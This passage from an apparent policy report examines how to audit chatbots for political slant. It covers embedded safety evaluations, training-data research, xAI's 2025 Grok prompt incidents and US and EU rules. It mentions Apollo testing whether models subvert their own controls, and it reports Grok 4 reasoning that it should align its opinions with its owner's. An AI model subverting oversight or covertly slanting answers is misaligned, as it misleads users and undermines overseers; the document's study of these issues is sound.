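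Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how much they depended on the missing evidence. That disclosure is better than silent censorship, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and their raw reasoning. A political audit should resemble the second case, because questions and answers about a rent cap rarely contain trade secrets.

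OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16.

| Group | What it is examining at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment and controls or those of their successors (six people, four months) |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation (six weeks) |
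| METR and Goodfire | Parts of a wider programme on alignment, safeguards and monitoring |

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets Apollo explain the limits of its work in public. Within three weeks, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that this could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

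OpenAI does not list political bias among the programme's subjects, and METR's work at Anthropic concerns risks from advanced AI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest, since it covers tests for manipulation. But a chatbot can omit one side's arguments without deceiving or manipulating anyone in the sense that such tests usually target.

An embedded team assigned to examine political bias could check claims that outsiders can't. For example, it could publish the figures missing from OpenAI's estimate of political bias in real ChatGPT traffic, such as the sample size, without releasing any conversations. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that repeatable tests matter alongside access. For political slant they probably matter more, because a citizen who distrusts both the company and its chosen evaluator can send a published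 prompt from an ordinary account and read the reply.

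## What disclosure of training data and instructions can show

An outside test can show that a chatbot writes weaker speeches for opponents of a rent cap than for supporters, but auditors can rarely tell why from the speeches. The cause could be the training text, the preferences of the people who rated the chatbot's answers, a line in the system prompt or the results of a web search. Developers know far more about these than outsiders do, and an auditor would learn something different from each document they might disclose.

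| Disclosure | What an auditor could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | Whether certain outlets or languages dominate or are missing | What the text argues, and how much of it the developer kept |
| Full pretraining data | How often documents argue each side, and whose wording they repeat | Whether the model's answers follow the data |
| Preference data and rater guidelines | Which political answers raters preferred, and what the company told them to reward | How strongly the model picked up the preference |
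| Published behaviour rules | What the company wants the model to do, which auditors can test | Whether the model does it |
| System prompt | The standing instructions behind a product's answers | Slant from training or search, and any instruction missing from the published version |

### How partisan text changes a model

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) report an early, direct test of the link between data and slant. They further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news sites or Reddit, after removing text that a classifier had flagged as potentially hateful. Training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models' Political Compass scores in the direction of the text's slant. Left-wing Reddit posts took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. That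 shift is probably too large to be explained by the quiz's sensitivity to wording, but most of the others were small.

In a newer, more tightly controlled experiment, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, 2026) trained copies of the same model on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, using a shared set of 52,304 articles. Simulated users then argued with each copy for five turns, and grader models recorded whether the copy accepted their arguments. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller of two Qwen3 models accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users'. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted right-wing users' arguments 1.2 points more often. The other model, four times the size, accepted left-wing users' arguments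 more often by 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and by 0.1 points after training on Grokipedia.

Only the training text differed between the copies, so the comparison is good evidence that data can cause a slant. The comparison doesn't show how much either encyclopedia matters when it is a tiny part of a training set.

Governments can influence models in the same way without controlling the developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 further on three kinds of Chinese-language documents: news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and random web pages. All three made the model's answers more favourable to China's government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave a more favourable answer than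 the original almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, while the retrained one denied it and cited "people's democracy". Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so a model trained on more might change less.

### What pretraining and post-training each contribute

Those experiments added text to a finished model. Researchers can study the data a model originally learned from only if the developer publishes it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three model families with open data, including OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. They had two language models label large samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

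| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, sample answers to imitate | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preferences between answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

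The exact shares are uncertain because, in a check on news articles, the labelling models marked 14% of the neutral ones as partisan and missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. The direction of the imbalance is probably right, because a separate count based on the known leanings of news sites showed the same direction in three of the four pretraining datasets.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy areas, such as migration and social welfare. They scored the data as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. With 700 documents in favour and 300 against, the score would be 0.4. They scored the models on 239 statements from European voting questionnaires, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement in varied wordings. The average correlation between the two scores was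 0.88.

This is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because each correlation is based on only eight policy areas and the pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model might therefore match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't establish causation. However, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found a similar pattern in eight models, whose answers about US Supreme Court cases aligned with the training data but not strongly with public opinion. This is evidence against the idea that models simply reflect public opinion.

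Researchers disagree about what post-training adds. In OLMo 3, the base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, and the sample answers used in post-training took a stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. But in the name-swapping audit described earlier, Elbouanani and colleagues found that post-trained models were less biased than base models, though in the same direction. The type of test may explain part of the difference. Base models often fail to follow an instruction to agree or disagree, and their inconsistent answers average out near zero, so post-training appears to add a lean.

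Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for political lean in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam had already used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to identify a pattern in that activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. The new study gave 84 unfinished sentences to the model's base and post-trained versions. The base version wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained version described both subjects neutrally, and its scores on the internal pattern covered less than a quarter of the base version's range.

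Post-training had not removed the partisan pattern, though. In Tam's earlier work, artificially strengthening the pattern made the post-trained model write more partisan text, sometimes for the party opposite the one intended. Tam warns that clues about a user's politics could have a similar effect. That would fit with how many models shift their answers for conservative and progressive askers. But the study covers one small model from 2024 and doesn't show that this mechanism causes those shifts.

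Pretraining data may help an auditor predict which way a model will lean, but post-training has more influence over when the lean appears. An auditor who saw only the pretraining data would therefore know little about when to expect it.

### What a reader of the data could miss

Waight and colleagues also searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that appear in news articles scripted or selected by the state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the rate reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so an auditor who only checked a list of sources for such sites would have missed the other 88%.

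*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, which could support similar searches for many other governments. However, researchers can run these searches only on training data they have access to.

A careful reader can miss a slant even with access to the full data. *f-INE* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added 50 biased examples about each of several subjects to a clean post-training set, and the model became negative about those subjects. One example answers a request for two of Joe Biden's diplomatic initiatives, then adds that critics think they may be more about optics than effective change. A newspaper could print that remark, and a reviewer who came across it among thousands of other examples would have little reason to object.

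Data with no political content can also change a model's politics in ways an auditor could not predict from reading it. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved substantially away from the original model's political views, but usually in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction.

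The data a developer excludes also matters. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of an open multilingual model filtered Russian-language web pages. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on topics such as LGBT rights, so the surviving text reflects the state's position rather than what Russians think. The argument is reasonable, but the choice is politically contentious. Critics can dispute the filter because the developers documented it. A list of the sources used might not have revealed it.

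Preference data would give more direct evidence of what a company rewarded. Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 pairs of equally well-written answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a rent cap and the other opposing it. If raters preferred the supportive answer 600 times, the model learned from data that favored rent caps. The rater guidelines would then help the auditor tell whether the company had asked for that result or the raters had followed their own opinions.

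### Tracing an answer to its data

With a fully open model, an auditor can start from a slanted answer and look for its possible sources in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo 2, whose training data contains 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds strings of words in an answer that also appear verbatim in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual strings, limiting their number to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, and shows up to ten documents for each. A typical answer of 458 tokens yields at most 23 strings and takes less than five seconds to process.

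If OLMo wrote that a rent cap would protect families from "landlords who squeeze them for profit", the tool could show whether that phrase appears in campaign leaflets or news reports. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. The model might have written the same phrase without training on the matching document, and its negative portrayal of landlords might come from thousands of documents that share no wording with the answer. The tool also can't trace an omission, such as leaving out the argument about building and repair, because there are no words to search for.

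Other methods estimate a document's influence without an exact match. Some compare the model's internal states when it processes the document and the answer, and others estimate how training on the document would have changed the answer. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and found little agreement between methods of different types. An auditor who blames a slanted answer on one newspaper might therefore blame a different one after switching methods. Training a model with and without the suspect text, as in the Grokipedia experiment, gives much firmer evidence but is too expensive to do for every disputed answer.

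### Grok's instructions in 2025

A company can change a chatbot's politics much faster through its instructions than through its training data. On May 14, 2025, someone at xAI altered the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that the public could comment on every change.

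Around the July 4 weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Because the prompts were public, outsiders could compare these instructions with the chatbot's behaviour. In Fortune (2025), Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the nonprofit CivAI, linked the new instructions to an apparent shift to the right in Grok's answers.

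The New York Times tested that link by putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder. Its reporters concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok avoided the question under a May prompt but answered it under a July one. If only the prompt changes, it must account for any consistent difference in the answers. The reporters could not have run this test without the published prompts. Because they used the API, the answers they got may not match what X users saw at the time.

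The published record was less useful when Grok posted antisemitic messages on July 8. xAI explained that an update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of those instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the published history. xAI was updating the GitHub page by hand, so the page did not always match the instructions Grok was running.

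In another case that month, Grok 4 sometimes responded to questions about its opinion by searching for what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had said on the subject. An instruction may not have caused this. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and should align itself with the company. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, which outsiders could see on GitHub. But if xAI's explanation is right, the earlier prompt would not have shown the fault, and outsiders would have had to question Grok to discover it.

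### Hidden layers and silent changes

A published prompt may also be only part of a model's instructions. The model's developer writes some, and a business that builds a chatbot on the model can add more. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) note that there may be nobody who can see the complete set. They add that asking the model does not solve this, because some prompts tell it to keep its rules confidential.

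Neumann and colleagues tested whether the placement of information in a prompt affects a model's bias. They told six commercial models about people from 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models wrote more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. The study concerns social groups, so it doesn't show that placement affects policy slant in the same way. Auditors have a reason to check, though, because a company could put a stored profile of the user's politics in the system prompt.

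Auditors can often detect a change in hidden instructions from the answers alone. *Don't Change My View* describes a method for this, adapted from a test for stolen system prompts:

1. The auditor asks a chatbot a fixed set of questions several times each, then repeats the exercise at a later date.
2. Software converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages each batch.
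3. The software measures how similar the two averages are.
4. It shuffles the earlier and later answers to each question many times and recalculates the similarity. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as far apart as the real ones, it reports a change.

In experiments that simulated such changes, the method was right in 95% to 100% of cases. Some of the altered prompts instructed the model to be a believer in a political conspiracy theory without mentioning this, and the questions covered only general politics. In 50 trials with a real Grok 4 prompt, the method caught all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in the other 13.

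An alarm shows that the answers have changed but not why, or in which political direction. A new formatting rule might set one off. A daily test with a 5% threshold would also produce about 18 false alarms a year if nothing had changed (0.05 × 365). An auditor could require stronger evidence for each alarm and then grade the two batches of answers for slant.

The method would be most useful alongside a published prompt. If a chatbot's political answers change sharply while its published prompt stays the same, an auditor has reason to ask the company what else it changed. On July 8, 2025, this comparison could have given an auditor reason to ask xAI that question before the company explained what had happened.

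### What developers have to publish

The European Union's AI Act is one of two laws that now require some disclosure of training data. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers both pretraining and post-training, and asks for the main public datasets, any use of licensed, user or synthetic data, and the steps taken to respect copyright. For text collected from the web, large providers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, while smaller companies can list fewer. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

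California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. The summary must include details such as the data's sources or owners, the number and types of data points, any cleaning, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information.

Neither law requires a political breakdown of the data, the rater guidelines or the system prompt. (The next section covers the further documents that US agencies must request from their vendors.) The EU's list of domains is probably the most useful item for an auditor of slant, who could use it to count partisan news sites, as Ceron and colleagues did. But the list leaves out most small websites, and the Chinese example shows that official text can spread far beyond official sites. A high-level summary written for California could give an auditor almost nothing to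 test, even if it is accurate.

Some developers go far beyond these requirements. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data itself, so outsiders could count the political documents in it. Most large companies disclose much less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the areas companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. xAI publishes its chatbot's instructions but discloses little else.

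### Trade secrets, copyright and privacy

Companies spend heavily on selecting and filtering data, and competitors could copy their methods from a detailed disclosure. xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing among other things that the law would take its trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for the exact data mixture and filters. It is much weaker for a system prompt, which outsiders can sometimes extract from the model and which xAI already publishes. The case for secrecy is weaker still for behaviour rules, because users need to know what a model is supposed to do to tell whether it is malfunctioning.

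Copyright is a stronger reason not to release full datasets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tracing tool can expose copyrighted text, personal information and toxic content. Authors may want to know whether their books were copied without permission for training, but still object to a release that copies them again. A company's fear that a list of sources will lead to lawsuits is different, because authors may have no other way to discover that they have a claim.

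Privacy matters most for preference data, which may include conversations with real users. As with usage data, a company could avoid most of these problems by letting auditors analyse the data on its own servers and publish only totals. Ceron and colleagues' table of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, for example, doesn't reveal private conversations or reproduce books. The auditors would need to draw the samples themselves to guard against a misleading selection, and to publish their labelling rules, because a different definition of "left-leaning" could change the result.

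Disclosure could also help people who want to manipulate models. A propagandist who knows exactly how a filter works can write text that passes it. Waight and colleagues warn that governments already have an incentive to influence models through the media they control. A developer can reduce this risk by explaining what a filter is meant to remove and reporting how much it removed, without releasing the code.

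### Whether auditors need the data at all

Paired prompts can reveal a slant without access to the training data, and the answers are better evidence of slant than the data because they are what users read. A model trained on more left-leaning documents can still answer neutrally after post-training, and training on a dataset about sports can change a model's political slant. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the composition of the data so that researchers can investigate where a model's behaviour comes from. They don't argue that developers should use equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

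Output tests are less useful for identifying causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models from different regions rated political figures differently, but it could not separate the effects of training data, language and moderation policy because the researchers couldn't see inside the systems. The right correction depends on the cause. A company can remove a bad instruction in minutes, but changing what a model learned in pretraining may require retraining it.

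Training data can also help auditors decide what to test. After finding state-scripted news in open Chinese datasets, Waight and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China in Chinese and English. The Chinese answers were substantially more favourable to China, a difference that an audit in English alone would have missed. State media's influence may persist in newer models. Messing, one of the study's co-authors, reports that these models complete phrases from state media more often than the models in the original study did, which suggests that they have memorised more of them.

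Developers should disclose system prompts and behaviour rules first, because these are easy to publish and auditors can test them straight away. Disclosing full training data is worth the trouble mainly when a test has found a slant and its cause is in dispute. For example, if a developer said its chatbot wrote weak speeches against rent caps because the web has too few arguments against them, an auditor with access to the training data could count those arguments.

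## Rules on chatbot slant in the United States, the European Union and China

An audit finding has legal force only if a rule attaches a consequence to it. So far the US government has mainly set conditions for the models it buys. The European Union requires the largest online services to assess their own risks and pay for an audit. China requires a chatbot to pass a content test before the public can use it.

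| Rule | Who defines the baseline | What companies must test or disclose | Who checks | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rules | The White House, in two broad principles | Basic documents for every purchase, and bias tests if the agency wants them | The agency that buys the model | Correction, then loss of the contract |
| US consumer protection (proposed) | The Federal Trade Commission, based on what consumers expect | Any ideological aim that users would not expect | The Commission and the courts | A deception case |
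| EU Digital Services Act | Nobody | A yearly assessment of risks, including risks to civic discourse | An audit firm, then the European Commission | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act | Nobody | Model documentation, and risk tests for the most advanced models | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or withdrawal of the model |
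| Chinese standard for generative AI | The state | Tests with fixed sample sizes and pass rates | The provider or a testing firm, then the internet regulator | No registration, or suspension |

### What US agencies ask of their vendors

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) gives agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending.

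It contains two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

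The ban on building in judgements is narrow. A company breaks it by telling its raters to reward arguments for rent caps, but may not break it if its model learns the same lean from web text, even though users get the same answers either way. The exception for judgements that users can see also allows an openly slanted model. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt.

Agencies must request four things whenever they seek to buy a language model, and may request more if the planned use calls for it.

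| Minimum, for every purchase | Enhanced, at the agency's discretion |
|---|---|
| An acceptable use policy | Training steps that affect factual accuracy, and system prompts |
| A model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores | Content filters, and tests in which people try to provoke biased answers |
| Tutorials or guides for users | Results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests |
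| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | Training done abroad, and changes made to comply with any other government's rules |

None of the minimum documents has to contain a test for political slant. The enhanced list mentions "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", but only in brackets, as an example of how a vendor might test. The memo doesn't specify the prompts, the number of answers, the grader or the score a model must reach. One vendor could therefore submit results from OpenAI's test and another from Anthropic's, and the agency would have no common scale for comparing them.

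Agencies must make the relevant requirements "material" to the contract, so a breach can justify withholding payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Vought also told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

The memo covers civilian and military agencies. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them anyway. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences and AI that contractors use for their own paperwork. It expires on December 11, 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

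### How agencies have applied the memo

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, includes a contract clause that is stricter than OMB's memo in several ways.

Under the clause, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The rule covers the system's behaviour, so the department doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the slant. The contractor must run documented bias tests, using paired prompts where feasible, and verify every year that the system still complies. It must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. If the department finds a serious violation, it notifies the contractor and sets a deadline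 for correcting the problem. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

The clause still has no pass mark. Suppose a contractor runs 1,350 pairs and 68 fail, 60 in favour of one party and 8 in favour of the other. If the model were balanced, the failures would split about evenly and chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the lean is systematic in the statistical sense. But the favoured party gets better help in only 4.4% of pairs (60 of 1,350), and officials could disagree about whether that breaches the clause.

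The clause also leaves unclear who writes the questions. Its phrase "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" could mean either the contractor or the government. The department's guidance calls for "independent testing", but the clause assigns the tests to the contractor, who gives the government a summary on request. The public has no right to see the results. Officials found it hard to apply the policy to research, so the clause does not cover the contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories.

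The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for much of the government. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" but did not define the phrase. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the agency published that draft on March 6 and a revised one, limited to language models, on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that contractors would have to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" under the unbiased AI principles, and pass obligations on to their subcontractors. GSA took comments until August 3.

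Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, supports the aim of nonpartisan government AI but points out that it is hard to enforce when a model's answers vary at random. An auditor can manage this variation by collecting more answers. The bigger problem is that a contracting officer has no rule for deciding whether the model has failed, even with 1,225 graded answers.

### The FTC's theory of deception

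The purchasing rules don't apply to the chatbots that the public uses. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed to cover these chatbots under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply that ban to companies that secretly steer their models' answers.

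According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the reasoning is that AI companies have said or implied that their systems try to give users what they ask for as accurately as possible, and consumers reasonably believe this. On this reasoning, a company misleads users if it trains its model towards an ideological goal that they neither requested nor expect. Under the FTC's usual test, the misleading message or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers decide.

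The FTC would not treat ordinary errors as deception. If a model invents a fact because of the technology's limits, the company would be liable only if it misrepresented how often that happens. A company could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but only if the disclosure were prominent enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service might not be enough, and xAI's practice of posting Grok's instructions on GitHub probably wouldn't be either, because few of Grok's users read the site.

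The proposal also concerns state law. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to models' "truthful outputs". Its main example is Colorado's AI Act, which aims to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report the FTC's position that complying with the Colorado law could break federal law. Discrimination and discursive bias are separate faults, but the FTC's theory covers changes made to correct either.

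Colorado replaced its original law in May 2026. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) argues that even the original didn't conflict with the FTC Act, because a company could obey both by telling users what it had done. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a previous FTC chair, adds that the FTC never identifies a state law that requires deception.

### The case for the proposal

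The FTC (2026) presents the statement as an application of its existing powers, and part of the argument is sound. A company shouldn't advertise a chatbot as objective while secretly instructing it to favour one side, because users can rarely detect this themselves.

Moriarty criticizes the proposal but thinks that many readers misunderstand it. The legal theory covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A company could sell an openly left-wing or right-wing chatbot as long as it didn't suggest that the chatbot was neutral. On this reading, the FTC would compare a company's instructions with its advertising and wouldn't need to decide what a neutral answer is.

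So an output test alone could not prove a violation. If auditors found that a chatbot wrote weak speeches against a rent cap, the FTC would still have to show that the company had steered it that way. The best evidence would be system prompts, rater guidelines and internal messages, which the FTC can demand in an investigation but most auditors can't.

Some supporters want the FTC to go further. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank focused on foreign threats, argues that hidden influence from other governments misleads users as much as a developer's own agenda. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD asks for labels on answers that rely heavily on media controlled by hostile states. It compares these labels to existing rules that require advertisers to disclose hidden connections behind an endorsement.

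The comparison works best for web search, where the product has a list of the pages it retrieved. It is much weaker for training data, because methods for tracing an answer to particular documents often disagree. FDD's proposal would also not cover the Kalamazoo Beacon, a supposed local news site that published only stories about one Michigan candidate, because the proposed label applies only to foreign sources.

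### First Amendment objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting speech because of the views it expresses, but it doesn't require private companies to be neutral. CyberScoop reports opposition from across the political spectrum to the FTC's proposal. Much of that opposition is based on this difference between government and private speakers.

The fullest version of this argument comes from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign for digital rights and free expression. They argue that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data, decides which answers to reward and writes a system prompt. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies engage in protected expression when they select and arrange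 posts. The Court also wrote that government may not "un-bias" private expression to achieve what it considers the right balance.

The groups ask readers to imagine an agency announcing that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must therefore change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few Americans would call that consumer protection. The groups add that a later administration could use the same power against models whose answers on climate or vaccines it disliked.

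Courts may not accept the whole analogy. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the constitutional protection might be weaker if a company leaves decisions about content to AI. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

The proposal's examples make it easier to attack. The FTC warns of developers who correct "historical injustices" in the facts or pursue "so-called 'equity'", and the order on government purchasing targets concepts such as systemic racism. The three groups see this as evidence that the government objects to one side's views. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* goes further, claiming that the FTC could punish a company because its model mentioned slavery. That overstates the proposal, since an accurate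 account of slavery is not a distortion. A company's lawyers might still advise caution, because the FTC doesn't clearly define "accuracy" or "ideological objectives".

Another objection concerns the disclaimer. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the US government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A statement that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. If the company sincerely believes that its model is accurate, the government would be making it say something it disputes.

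Critics also doubt that the FTC has shown any deception. The three groups point out that it cites no survey of what users expect and relies on advertising that varies between companies. For example, xAI promises a "truth-seeking" companion and Anthropic a "safe, accurate, and secure" one. Moriarty notes that in an earlier case, against the tractor maker International Harvester, the FTC refused to treat mere silence about a hazard as deception, because almost any sale could then imply almost any promise.

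The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shows that the opposition extends beyond the left. R Street, which favours free markets, shares the FTC's concern about state regulation and cites more than 1,800 AI-related proposals pending across the country. But it opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by federal officials and wants the agency to deal instead with state laws that burden interstate commerce.

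Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer First Amendment objections by saying that it targets misleading commercial claims, which the amendment doesn't protect. That answer is convincing when a company makes a specific false claim. If a company advertised that its chatbot treats both parties equally in 99% of paired tests but had measured 80% itself, the FTC could bring a case without judging anyone's politics. The answer is much less convincing when the FTC infers a promise of neutrality just from the fact that a company sells a chatbot.

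Both FTC commissioners voted to seek comments on the document, which the Federal Register lists as a proposed policy statement. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. The proposal is not binding, and the law firm BCLP (2026) describes even a final policy statement as the least binding form of agency guidance, so the FTC would have to persuade a court in each case. The statement could still influence companies that want to avoid an investigation. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the FTC's examples of suspect conduct include changing outputs under political pressure, which could describe a company that adjusted its chatbot to please the FTC.

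### Disclosures that US courts might accept

These objections also affect what Congress or a state could require of an audit. A law that required every chatbot to meet a government neutrality score would probably fail, because officials would be deciding which private speech was balanced enough. The government has more freedom when it buys a model for its own use, and even the three groups accept that the purchasing order may be lawful for such purchases.

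They think some disclosure laws could survive too. They find a requirement to publish the system prompt most promising, because the prompt already exists and publishing it doesn't require the company to take a position. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some level of disclosure. A requirement to publish a standard model card could also survive if the card were limited to facts such as the sources of training data.

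Bias scores are harder to defend because they depend on a baseline and a grader, both of which people dispute, so a court might not consider them "purely factual". The three groups think benchmarks are not yet reliable enough for a legal mandate, but they would allow them as evidence for claims that companies choose to make.

A law could more safely require a company to publish the prompts and raw answers from any test it advertises, and leave others to grade the answers. The First Amendment also does not stop a university or newspaper from running its own audit and publishing a harsh verdict. It protects their speech from the government as much as the developer's.

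### The Digital Services Act and civic discourse

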